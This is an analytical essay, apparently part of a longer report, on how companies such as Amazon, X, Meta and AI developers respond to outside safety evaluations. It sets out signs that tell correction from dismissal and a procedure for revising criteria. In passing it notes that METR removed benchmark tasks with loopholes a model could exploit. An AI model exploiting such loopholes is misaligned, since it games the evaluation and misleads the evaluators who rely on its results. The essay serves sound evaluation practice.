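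Two indicators also concern the institute's own activities. They record whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that the institute itself recruited public figures to sign such a statement. A company could fairly object that the second indicator measures agreement with a campaign.

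The two indicators probably have little effect on the ranking. If reviewers weighted all ten indicators in that domain equally, each would count for a sixtieth of the overall grade, and getting an A instead of an F on both would add about 0.13 points. The only smaller gap in the ranking is the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba. Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba did neither, so these indicators may be why Z.ai ranks fifth.

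### Recalculating the ranking

The complaint that the weights are arbitrary is true of most composite scores, including the benchmark averages discussed earlier. It matters only if other reasonable weights would change the result.

The published domain grades are letters that appear to be rounded down, so a C- could represent any score from 1.7 to just under 2.0. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so multiplying it by six gives their total. To drop a domain, a reader can subtract its score from the total and divide by five. To double a domain's weight, the reader can add its score again and divide by seven. For example, xAI's total is 6 × 0.65, or 3.90. Its F in Current Harms represents a score between 0 and 0.7, so its average without that domain is between 0.64 and 0.78.

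| Company | Published score | Without Existential Safety | Without Current Harms | Governance counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.85–2.93 | 2.59–2.65 | 2.71–2.75 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.40–2.48 | 2.28–2.34 | 2.24–2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.15–2.21 | 1.95–2.01 | 1.97–2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.44–1.58 | 1.38–1.44 | 1.32–1.37 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.92–1.06 | 0.66–0.72 | 0.75–0.85 |
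| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.90–1.04 | 0.64–0.70 | 0.85–0.89 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.56–0.66 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.42–0.56 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.40–0.50 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.26–0.40 | 0.28–0.38 |

The top four companies keep their places in all three versions, and would also keep them if we dropped or doubled any other single domain. Without Existential Safety, only Z.ai and Alibaba could swap places, but Anthropic's grade rises from C+ to B- and OpenAI's from C to C+. The institute's focus on existential risk therefore makes the leading companies look worse but barely changes their order.

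The lower places are less stable. Without Current Harms, xAI could rise from seventh place to fifth, and Mistral might pass DeepSeek. With Governance counted twice, Alibaba almost certainly passes Z.ai. A company in the bottom five can fairly say that its exact place depends on the weights, but not that a modest change to them would put it near the top.

xAI would also need a good reason to leave out Current Harms. It could point to flaws in the benchmarks, but reviewers also criticised the company over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual images of minors. Those reports belong in any assessment of current harm.

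Outsiders can't do this check within each domain, because reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. Not every reviewer graded every domain. If five reviewers graded a domain and one had given Alibaba a D instead of a D-, Alibaba's overall score would have been 0.01 higher, enough to close the published gap with Z.ai. The institute could publish the range of grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

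### SaferAI's fixed criteria

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, publishes the weights it uses in its ratings. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would score 51%, so the low scores don't just reflect impossible standards.

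For each of the 780 individual scores, the researchers give quotations from the framework, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement. A company can therefore dispute a particular score, and readers can calculate how much difference changing it would make.

SaferAI's ranking puts Meta (21%) ahead of Google DeepMind (20%), whereas the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only the commitments in each framework, and that Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording than Meta's. The index also covers research and other practices. The one-point gap is also small. Raising three of Google DeepMind's scores from 25% to 50% would add about 1.2 points if all 65 criteria counted equally.

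Even with detailed criteria, SaferAI's scores are open to some of the same objections as the index. The researchers checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good, so a company could score well even if its danger threshold is far too high. They also note that xAI did not follow its framework when it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report evaluation results, despite having committed to sharing them. Anthropic's 34% is for a version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

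SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses this, but lower-ranked companies may reasonably ask whether G42 had an advantage because SaferAI knew what the graders would look for. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on its evidence for the Safety Frameworks domain, although the institute's own reviewers decide the grades. If both organisations mark down the same framework, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two fully independent assessments.

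### When a company skips the survey

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the Summer 2026 survey, and the other four companies did not. Sixteen of its 35 questions are about whistleblowing policies, which many companies don't publish. A company that skips the survey can lose marks both because reviewers have less evidence about its practices and because answering is itself an indicator.

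The largest changes in rank coincided with changes in participation. In December 2025, Meta was the only American company that had not responded to the survey, according to Kulp. It answered the next one and rose two places, while xAI stopped answering and fell three. Both moves may have other causes. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework, and the institute had added an indicator on safety incidents, which probably lowered xAI's score.

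If Mistral has whistleblowing protections as good as Meta's, describing them in the survey might have raised its Governance grade from an F to a D+, which would add between 0.1 and 0.28 to its overall score. This could put Mistral ahead of DeepSeek but not xAI. The missing answers may therefore make Mistral's grade too low, but they probably don't explain why it is near the bottom.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says the institute contacted Mistral many times. A company that had the chance to answer the survey can't fairly blame the evaluator for the missing evidence, though it can still publish its answers and ask for a new grade. The institute could also grade all nine companies on public evidence alone, so readers could see how much the survey changes the results.

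### Companies under different rules

American AI companies commonly make voluntary safety commitments, while Chinese companies are guided more by laws, draft rules and government standards, so a scorecard that mainly credits voluntary commitments would favour American companies. To reduce this bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain. In the December 2025 edition, the reviewers commended several practices that Chinese regulation requires.

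Some bias against Chinese companies may remain, because three of the ten Information Sharing indicators concern schemes run by the G7, the European Union and the 2024 Seoul summit, and China isn't a member of the G7 or the EU. If all ten indicators counted equally, getting full marks instead of none on these three would raise a company's overall score by 0.2. This could lift DeepSeek past xAI, but not Z.ai or Alibaba past Meta.

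The objection is weaker for Risk Assessment, where all three Chinese companies got an F. The institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the risks of the most advanced models, so the companies can't argue that the graders overlooked legally required tests for dangerous abilities.

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, reported on how often Chinese companies publish safety results. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results specific to the model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine of those had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company had tested a model for safety. Baptista stresses in *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats* that the count measures public disclosure,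 not whether the companies tested their models internally.

Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis also warned against using the companies' percentages as a safety ranking, because companies differ in how they name versions and sizes. SemiAnalysis did not apply a main model's result to its other versions. If two companies each publish a safety report on their main model, but one releases it in a single size and the other in ten, their disclosure rates are 100% and 10%, although they have published the same amount of safety information.

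According to The Indian Express, SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released an advanced text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding doesn't depend on how companies count their models, and a company could refute it by pointing to one such model and its test results. Leading American companies have published safety reports for some of their major models, but SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers, so its count can't show how much less Chinese companies disclose.

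## Telling an attempt to correct a finding from an attempt to dismiss it

Mistral answered its low safety grade by naming a cause that readers could check, while xAI answered an earlier grade with what seemed to be an automatic message about the media. The cause Mistral named explained little of its grade, but the graders could investigate it. Outsiders can't see a company's motives, so they have to judge by how it pursues its objection. Some actions are much easier for a company that wants the finding corrected than for one that wants it forgotten.

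### Seven signs of a correction

The first thing to look for is a specific flaw. The charity in the self-harm example can act on "the grader misread replies 14, 90 and 131" but not on "the methodology is flawed". A vague objection can still be honest if the evaluator withheld its questions, as Google said Common Sense Media did. A long list of specific flaws can also mislead. The charity's scripts might contain forty real typing errors, none of which changes any of the 12 dangerous replies.

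A company that wants an accurate number will say which way a flaw pushes the result, and ideally how far. But a company can still mislead readers by choosing which flaws to report. Suppose a test has eight flaws, five that make the product look worse and three that make it look better. If the company reports only the five, readers will adjust the score too far in the product's favor, even though everything the company said is true.

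Outsiders should be able to check a company's objection, because a company whose errors can be exposed has a reason to be careful. Sometimes the company has a good reason to keep its evidence private, since the evidence may contain users' private conversations or describe how to get past its safeguards. But a company can also let outsiders check the trivial part of its objection while keeping the important part private.

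It is even better if the company supplies the data needed to settle the dispute. A single number may not be enough. Meta, for example, gave a figure of 0.02% without a total or a definition.

Another sign that a developer is trying to correct a finding is that it applies the same objection to results it likes. A developer that rejects single-exchange tests when it scores badly should stop advertising its good scores on them. However, a developer may have no such favourable result to give up, or may give up one that no longer matters, such as a score for a product it has stopped selling.

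Timing also matters, because an objection made before a test is run can't be a reaction to the score. But many companies first hear of a test when a reporter asks for comment, so it would be unfair to blame them for objecting late. An early objection isn't conclusive either, since a company could send every evaluator the same long list of reservations and later cite whichever one fits the result.

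The last sign, that the company proposes a repair and accepts the result of the repaired evaluation even if it is bad for the company, is probably the most informative. A company that only wants a dismissal has a strong reason not to do this, because it would give up control of the outcome. However, the repair could take years, in which case the proposal would delay the finding. An evaluator can guard against this by asking the company to write down beforehand what repair would satisfy it and what result it would then accept.

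None of these signs is conclusive. Suppose that 60% of companies that want a correction hand over their transcripts, and 20% of those that want a dismissal do. If a company hands over its transcripts, a reader who first thought the two motives equally likely should put the chance that it wants a correction at 75%. Repeating this calculation for each of the seven signs would be a mistake, because they tend to occur together. A company with good records can easily name the flaw, give its direction and supply the data, whatever its motive.

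### Amazon and the tests of its face software

In 2018 and 2019, Amazon disputed outside testers' findings about Rekognition, its service for analysing and matching faces in images. Its objections are harder to classify than either of the replies above.

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of members of Congress with about 25,000 police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 of the 535 members, or about 5%. Amazon objected that the ACLU had left the confidence threshold, the lowest score at which the software reports a match, at the default of 80%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but recommended at least 95% for police work. Matt Wood, who ran Amazon's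 AI services, recommended 99%. Amazon also reran the test on a larger set of faces and reported no misidentifications.

On its face, this was a good objection because it identified a specific setting, the match threshold, gave the direction of the error and included a rerun. The threshold matters more as databases grow. If a search of 25,000 mugshots produces a false match for 5% of innocent people, a search of 250,000 would produce one for about 40% of them, assuming the errors are independent. But a higher threshold also makes the software miss more true matches, so a rerun that reports only false matches is incomplete.

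But Amazon had not held its police customers to this standard. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, begins with a post on Amazon's blog, from before the ACLU's test, in which a police example used a threshold of 85%. Amazon gave the 95% and 99% recommendations on the same day. In early 2019 the news site Gizmodo reported that a police department in Oregon received the five closest matches to any face, however low their scores, and that Amazon had helped design the system. Wood defended the department on the grounds that officers reviewed every lead. Human review is a real protection, and the ACLU's test did not include it. Still, Amazon could not consistently call a test at 80% unrealistic and accept a police system with no minimum score.

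### The audit of gender classification

In January 2019 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published an audit of a different Rekognition feature, which labels a face as male or female. They had tested it in August 2018 on photographs of politicians from three African and three Nordic countries. It mislabelled 31% of the darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Wood replied the next day in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud computing business.) He made four main points:

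1. The auditors tested facial analysis, which guesses features such as gender, and not facial recognition, which matches one face to another.
2. They did not report the confidence level they used, and Amazon recommends 99% for police recognition.
3. They tested an outdated version, because Amazon had made significant improvements in November.
4. Amazon's own test of the new version, on 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups, found no significant difference in accuracy.

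The first point is correct, and the auditors had invited it by using the term "facial recognition products". But Amazon also sold facial analysis, so the finding that it mislabelled darker-skinned women still applied to a real product. The objection only blocks the further inference about wrongful arrests. A group of AI researchers defended that inference in an open letter, arguing that facial analysis and facial recognition are closely related, so bias in one is "cause for concern" in the other. The letter had about two dozen signatories when VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reported it, and 73 by the time of POGO's timeline.

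Two years later Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021), in *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, tested the link directly by running gender classifiers and face matchers on more than 127,000 mugshot-style photographs. If the classifier got the gender wrong in one of two photographs of different people, the matcher was less likely to confuse them, which makes sense because the two faces looked less alike to begin with. But the matcher was more likely to miss a match between two photographs of the same person if the classifier sometimes got that person's gender wrong. So a gender error doesn't predict a false match, the mistake that puts an innocent person under suspicion, and if anything predicts a missed match.

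Wood was therefore right that nobody could infer recognition errors from the audit, but recognition still needed testing, as the letter's signatories said. In December 2019, a NIST study of 189 algorithms found that many of them produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for African American and Asian faces as for white ones when checking whether two photographs showed the same person. The study did not include Amazon's software. AWS had said that the software could not be downloaded for outside testing, and had offered to work with NIST on a way around this.

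The second point is partly irrelevant and partly sound. The 99% recommendation was for police use of facial recognition, which Wood had just described as completely different from the feature the audit tested. But a confidence threshold does affect gender results. IBM, whose software was in the same audit, reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while the auditors found 16.97%. They traced the gap to IBM counting only answers with more than 99% confidence. Suppose a classifier labels 100 women and gets 17 wrong. If 60 of those labels have more than 99% confidence and two of the 60 are wrong, the error rate is 17% counting every label and about 3% counting only the confident ones. The lower figure leaves 40 women without an answer, so a report should give both.

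The third point was true, so the audit's findings apply only to the August 2018 version. Outsiders could test later versions, and Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) did so in *Saving Face*, which retested Rekognition in October 2019 on 1,600 photographs of celebrities. It identified gender correctly 99.75% of the time, and the gap between the best and worst groups had shrunk to half a percentage point, or two photographs in 400. On age, which no public audit had covered, it was still 29 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

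Qiu and colleagues found a similar improvement on the politicians' photographs, where Rekognition now correctly classified 96.7% of the darker-skinned women. They warn that companies may in effect have trained on those images. On the mugshot-style photographs, which nobody had used to criticise Amazon publicly, the software mislabelled 7.1% of African American women and 0.5% of white men.

That last result also bears on Wood's fourth point. In a sample of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, error rates like these would produce about 71 mistakes for the women and five for the men, a gap that would be hard to miss. Amazon's images may have been easier, or the software may have behaved differently at the time. We can't tell, because Amazon did not publish the images or the error rates.

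### What Amazon did with its objections

Wood called the audit's conclusions "false and misleading" and accused the researchers of amplifying them through the news media, but the flaws he named supported only the narrower claim that the audit was out of date and did not measure recognition. Amazon later said that the ACLU and the auditors had refused to make their training data and test settings public. POGO calls this false, because the audit's method had been available for about a year. But the auditors had not given the photographs to any company at the time of the test, so a complaint about the images alone would have been fair.

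Wood also showed signs of wanting to correct the finding. He offered to collaborate, and wrote that the researchers had not taken up the offer. IBM was in a similar position but behaved differently in public. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon’s Wrath* (2019) reports that the company described "a very fruitful relationship" with Buolamwini that informed a new database of a million images. IBM also disputed the numbers, as its 3.46% figure shows, but did not use the dispute to reject the finding.

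*Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025) recounts that Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face matching for a year in June 2020, then extended the suspension indefinitely in 2021. The first suspension came during nationwide protests against police racism, when IBM and Microsoft made similar announcements, so it is weak evidence that Amazon had changed its mind about the tests.

### When a company denies a finding and fixes the fault

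Raji and colleagues point out that Amazon and Microsoft both released new versions after audits and cited improvements. Meta blocked sexual role-play on minors' accounts while dismissing the Wall Street Journal's tests as manufactured. Such a fix is sometimes an admission that the finding was right, and readers tend to treat it as one, but companies also update their software all the time. Amazon dated its improvements to November 2018, two months before the audit came out.

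In American courts, a customer who falls on a shop's broken step generally can't use the shop's later repair to prove that it was negligent. One reason is that the shop might otherwise leave the step broken. Similarly, if critics treat every repair an AI company makes as proof of guilt, its lawyers will advise it to repair less, or to do so quietly.

It is more useful to judge the repair and the denial separately. Judging the repair means checking whether it works beyond the test that embarrassed the developer. Rekognition's gender gap nearly vanished on celebrity photographs while its age gap stayed at 29 points, which suggests a narrow fix. An evaluator can check how narrow a fix is by running new items of the same kind and of related kinds.

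Denying the fault does harm even if the company repairs it well. Customers who still use an older version don't learn that they should update, and other companies don't learn to look for the same fault. The denial also leaves a false record of the evaluator's reliability, which the company can cite the next time it disputes a finding. A company that fears legal liability can avoid most of this harm without admitting wrongdoing by publishing what it changed, when it made the change, and how the old and new versions perform on the same test.

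### X's lawsuit against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

Some companies take their objections to court. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that campaigns against hate and false information online. In June 2023 it said that X, then called Twitter, failed to act on 99% of hate posted by paying subscribers. It had reported 100 hateful posts through the site's reporting tool, and 99 were still up four days later.

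X's lawyer objected in a letter that CCDH had looked at a tiny number of posts on a site that carried some 500 million a day, and had not explained who judged them to be hateful. The complaint about size is weak because, if the 100 posts were a random sample of hateful ones, the true share left up would be between about 95% and nearly 100%, no matter how large the site is. The complaint about judgement is much stronger, since CCDH chose the posts and decided that they were hateful, and X's rules may have allowed some of them. The test shows that X left up 99 of the 100 posts CCDH reported, but it can't be used to estimate the share of all hateful posts that X leaves up.

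X sued CCDH at the end of July 2023 instead of publishing its own review of the 100 posts. Kolodny reports in *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* that X accused the group of a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers and claimed tens of millions of dollars in lost revenue. X argued that CCDH had broken the site's terms of service by automatically collecting (scraping) posts for another report, and had improperly obtained data from a company that monitors social media. X did not base its legal argument on a claim that CCDH had published falsehoods.

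X chose to sue over scraping rather than defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. A scraping claim can succeed even if all of the research is true, so the lawsuit could not have produced a better estimate of how much hate X removes.

On 25 March 2024 a federal judge in California, Charles Breyer, dismissed X Corp.'s lawsuit against nonprofit researchers, which he said was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk’s X Corp.’s Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers* explains that the institute and three civil liberties groups had urged the court not to let companies use contract claims to punish criticism. Its account is therefore not neutral, although the outcome is a matter of record. X appealed the trial court's ruling to the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals later in 2024,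 so anyone who relies on the dismissal should check what has happened on appeal.

Breyer's ruling did not establish that CCDH's research was sound, since X had not asked him to decide that. Companies also sue for reasons other than silencing critics. A platform has some duty to protect its users' data from bulk collection, and a company that loses customers to a false report deserves a remedy. But legal costs can stop a small evaluator even if it wins. The terms of service of AI products can expose evaluators to the same risk. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI developers to promise a "safe harbor", a commitment not to sue or suspend researchers who test their systems in good faith.

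### How industries have used demands for proof

The suspicion that companies use scientific caution to dismiss unwelcome findings comes largely from the history of tobacco. In December 1953, after several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the heads of the large American cigarette companies met in New York and hired a public relations firm. The next month they published a statement in hundreds of newspapers, questioning the evidence and promising to pay for more research. A 1969 internal memo from Brown & Williamson summarized the strategy: "Doubt is our product". *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) tells this history and traces the same methods in disputes over acid rain and climate change.

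Much of what the tobacco companies said was true. A correlation between smoking and cancer does not by itself prove a cause, and more research is nearly always possible. But the companies deceived people by treating these truths as reasons to conclude nothing, while their own scientists took the danger seriously.

A subtler method is to propose a general standard that would exclude an unwelcome result. Ong and Glantz (2001) used internal documents to describe a 1990s campaign by Philip Morris for rules of "good epidemiology", under which researchers would give little weight to any increase in risk smaller than a doubling. Second-hand smoke raises the risk of lung cancer by about 20 to 30%, so researchers following these rules would have discounted it. Small increases can matter a lot if many people are exposed. If 1% of non-smokers would get lung cancer anyway and smoke in the home raises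 this by a quarter, a million exposed non-smokers will have 2,500 extra cases.

The US Information Quality Act, passed in December 2000, gave such objections an official channel. It requires federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of information they publish, and lets affected people ask for corrections. In 2002, farming groups and an industry-backed organisation petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency over the weedkiller atrazine, which some studies had found disrupted frogs' hormones. The petitioners argued that the agency could not rely on these studies because it had not yet approved a standard test for hormone disruption. It was true that the agency had not approved a test, but the argument made that absence count in the product's favour.

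In 2004 the Washington Post counted 39 petitions with potentially broad effects and found that industry had filed 32 of them. Industry arguably used the procedure for delay, but the law itself doesn't favour industry. An environmental group used the same procedure to seek a correction to the government's habitat data for the endangered Florida panther, and in 2005 the Fish and Wildlife Service conceded errors.

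### How much proof is enough

Anyone who demands more proof assumes some view of how much is enough. Philosophers discuss this as a matter of inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. He would want far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

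A simple formula expresses the idea. Suppose p is the probability that a finding is right. Acting on it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. So it is worth acting if:

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose the charity's report makes it 40% likely that the assistant often gives dangerous advice to people at risk. If an unnecessary warning does a ninth as much harm as a missing one, a school should warn parents at any probability above 10%. A regulator considering a ban has to be more certain, because a ban would also cut off everyone the assistant helps. If a mistaken ban is three times as bad as a mistaken failure to ban, the regulator should wait until the probability is above 75%. The developer's reply that "the evidence is not conclusive" is true in both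 cases, but it is a good reason to hold off only for the regulator.

Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report the probability and leave the decision to others. This is good advice for evaluators, since a charity that publishes its rate and margin of error lets the school and the regulator each apply their own threshold. But evaluators have to make some choices before they have a rate to report. Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a study of the pollutant dioxin had counted different numbers of tumours. Someone has to decide how to classify a borderline slide or chatbot reply, and a rule of "when in doubt, call it harmless" shifts the risk of error onto whoever the product might hurt.

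Evaluators can also abuse the argument from inductive risk. If the possible harm is large enough, the formula seems to justify acting on almost any evidence. In practice the estimates of harm are guesses, and an evaluator who can choose them freely can justify any conclusion. The stakes also have no bearing on whether an objection is correct, such as an objection that the grader misread three replies.

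### Can anyone define harmful dissent?

Biddle and Leuschner (2015), in *Climate Skepticism and the Manufacture of Doubt*, used inductive risk to say when dissent damages the pursuit of knowledge itself, for instance by forcing researchers to spend their time answering bad objections. They distinguish producer risks, the costs that fall on a company if people wrongly believe its product is harmful, from public risks, the costs that fall on everyone else if people wrongly believe it is safe. In their view, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful in this sense if four conditions all hold:

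1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. It shows little tolerance for producer risks, at the expense of public risks.
4. The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

The tobacco companies' campaign meets all four conditions. Amazon's reply is harder to judge. Wrongful arrests are severe, but the audited feature was mainly for sorting photographs. The fourth condition holds, because a false alarm would harm Amazon while a missed flaw would harm people with darker skin. The second is doubtful. Amazon relied on an unpublished test, which falls short of scientific standards, but a company's blog post isn't a scientific paper, and Wood's distinction between facial analysis and facial recognition was sound.

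Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that tests based on bad faith, research standards or the distribution of risk don't reliably identify the dissent that people should worry about. Bad faith is hard to prove, and people with bad motives sometimes make good criticisms. Research standards are often vague or disputed, and a critic may be right to break with them. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable, so a test based on the distribution of risk depends on a contested value judgment. They add that a campaign against bad dissent can frighten honest critics, and that it would be better to make research institutions deserve the public's trust.

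These are serious problems if the purpose is to decide whose objections deserve a hearing. An evaluator who could dismiss a reply as "harmful dissent" would have a strong incentive to do so, and the three misread replies would stay in the count. But readers of an evaluation usually need to decide what to do while the dispute goes on, and seldom need to silence or ignore anyone. The third and fourth conditions help them decide by identifying who a delay would harm. If it would harm users, it is reasonable to warn them now and go on checking the objection.

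### The evaluators' own interests

An objector's motive does not show that the objection is wrong. In the 1950s the statistician R. A. Fisher, who smoked and was a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, argued that a gene might cause both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers have nine times the lung cancer rate of non-smokers and smoking is not the cause, whatever does cause the difference must be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody had found such a factor. Their reply did not depend on Fisher's smoking or his income from tobacco.

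Interests matter for claims that nobody can check. Readers have to take Amazon's private test of 12,000 images on trust, so it is fair to ask what Amazon stood to gain from the result. That question doesn't bear on the date of the audited version, which readers can check for themselves.

Evaluators have interests too. Four months after the Rekognition audit, Buolamwini (2019), in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*, asked Congress to halt police adoption of the technology. POGO was campaigning for legal limits on facial recognition when it published its timeline. In 2024 journalists published internal CCDH documents that listed "Kill Musk's Twitter" as a priority. These facts justify a closer look at how each evaluator chose its test items, but they don't change how many women Rekognition mislabelled or how many posts X left up.

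Publishing only the most newsworthy result can mislead readers even when no one is dishonest. Suppose a charity tests 20 assistants in 200 conversations each, and every assistant has a true failure rate of 3%. The chance that at least one of them fails 12 or more times is about 30%. If that happens and the charity publishes only its worst result, readers will see a failure rate of at least 6% and won't know about the other 19 tests. An evaluator should therefore say how many products it tested and publish all the results.

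With small changes, the seven signs also apply to evaluators. A good evaluator names the exact replies it objects to, says which way flaws in its own test bias the result, and lets others check its work. It is as suspicious of a surprisingly good score as of a bad one, fixes its rules before testing, and corrects its report when a developer turns out to be right. The ACLU could have answered Amazon's objection by reporting how many false matches occurred, and how many true matches were lost, at confidence thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99%.

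Developers can use research on the weaknesses of evaluations to dismiss a finding. Desai and colleagues, who found that safety benchmarks often disagree, acknowledge that people could use their findings to argue against safety evaluation in general, and write that they intend the opposite. Several of them work at Microsoft, and their funders include OpenAI and Google as well as Coefficient Giving, which supports work on AI risks, so it would be hard to predict the direction of any bias. The study does not show that "safety tests don't work", and developers who cite it fairly will say which benchmark they dispute and what they would accept as a better one.

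### The signs in four disputes

The table applies the signs to four disputes described earlier. "Unknown" means that the companies' public statements don't settle the point, and it should not count as a "no". Adding up the answers would be misleading. For example, the companies that replied to AISI named a real, checkable difference, but AISI had already published it, so their replies corrected nothing. OpenAI does best, but it had the easiest task because nobody had accused it of endangering anyone.

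| Sign | Anthropic and OpenAI on AISI's cyber test | Google on Common Sense Media's 2025 rating | Meta on the Wall Street Journal's tests | OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a specific flaw | Yes: normal safeguards were off | Partly: features that minors might not have, without a list | Partly: "manufactured" use | Yes, with examples of faulty problems |
| Says which way the flaw pushes the result | Implied: behaviour looks worse than in ordinary use | Implied: product looks worse | Implied: problem looks more common | Partly: faults in both directions, net effect unknown |
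| Outsiders can check it | Yes, in AISI's own report | No | No | Yes, for the published examples |
| Supplies data that would settle it | Partly: Anthropic replayed the attack; a rerun with release safeguards on is unknown | No; Google said it lacked the test questions | No: one percentage, without a total or definition | Partly: it did not fully audit the problems outside its selection |
| Applies it to favourable results | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Partly: it reported contamination that raised its own scores |
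| Raised it before the result | Unknown | No | No | No |
| Proposes a repair and accepts the result | Partly: OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on test conditions; acceptance of a new result is unknown | Unknown | No repair of the test; it changed the product | Partly: it recommended a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation |

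## Revising criteria after an objection

When a developer's objection turns out to be correct, the evaluator may have to change its criterion, the rule that sets what it measures, how it scores the result and what counts as safe. Even a better criterion can mislead readers, because a new score may reflect a change in the product or only the change in the criterion. A careful revision procedure lets readers tell whether the product changed.

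### The procedure

1. Log the objection, with its date, the flaw it alleges and the evidence. Without a log, nobody can check later whether the evaluator changed a rule because of a good argument or because a company kept complaining.
2. Before publication, send the developer the facts it can check, such as the model version, the settings and the transcripts, and set a deadline. An evaluator that skips this will learn of its mistakes after the headlines have appeared. If it sets no deadline, or invites comments on the conclusion too, the developer can delay the report or bargain over its wording.
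3. Print the developer's reply in full beside the finding. Otherwise most readers will see only the sentence or two that a newspaper quoted.
4. Have someone without a stake in the result decide whether the objection is correct, before anyone calculates the new scores. Evaluators tend to defend their own tests, and people who see the new scores first may choose a rule for its result.
5. Give the changed criterion a version number and a date, and list the changes. Otherwise two scores with the same name may come from different rules.
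6. Do a bridging run, which means scoring the same systems under the old and the new version. Without one, readers can't separate a change in the product from a change in the test.
7. Re-score old results under the new version, and keep the old scores available. Otherwise older products carry errors that newer ones escape.

Suppose the charity used to mark as dangerous every reply that named a medicine. After an objection, it exempts replies that name one only to warn against it. It then tests this year's assistant and finds six dangerous replies in 200, compared with 12 last year. A bridging run applies the old criterion to this year's replies and the new criterion to last year's.

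| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's assistant | 12 | 8 |
| This year's assistant | 10 | 6 |

The number of dangerous replies fell by six, and the new rule accounts for four of the six. The other two may reflect a safer assistant, but a difference that small could easily be chance.

The work involved in the last two steps depends on what the evaluator changed. If it changed only the grading or the calculation, it can re-score the stored replies. If it changed the questions or the harness, it has to run the systems again, which may be impossible once a developer has withdrawn an old model.

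### METR's new tasks and software

METR has revised its time horizon, the length of task a model would complete half the time, more than once. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a large revision in January, when METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. Most of the tasks it removed or modified had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes a model could exploit. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which AISI developed.

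METR then re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Its published comparison gives old and new figures for seven of them.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
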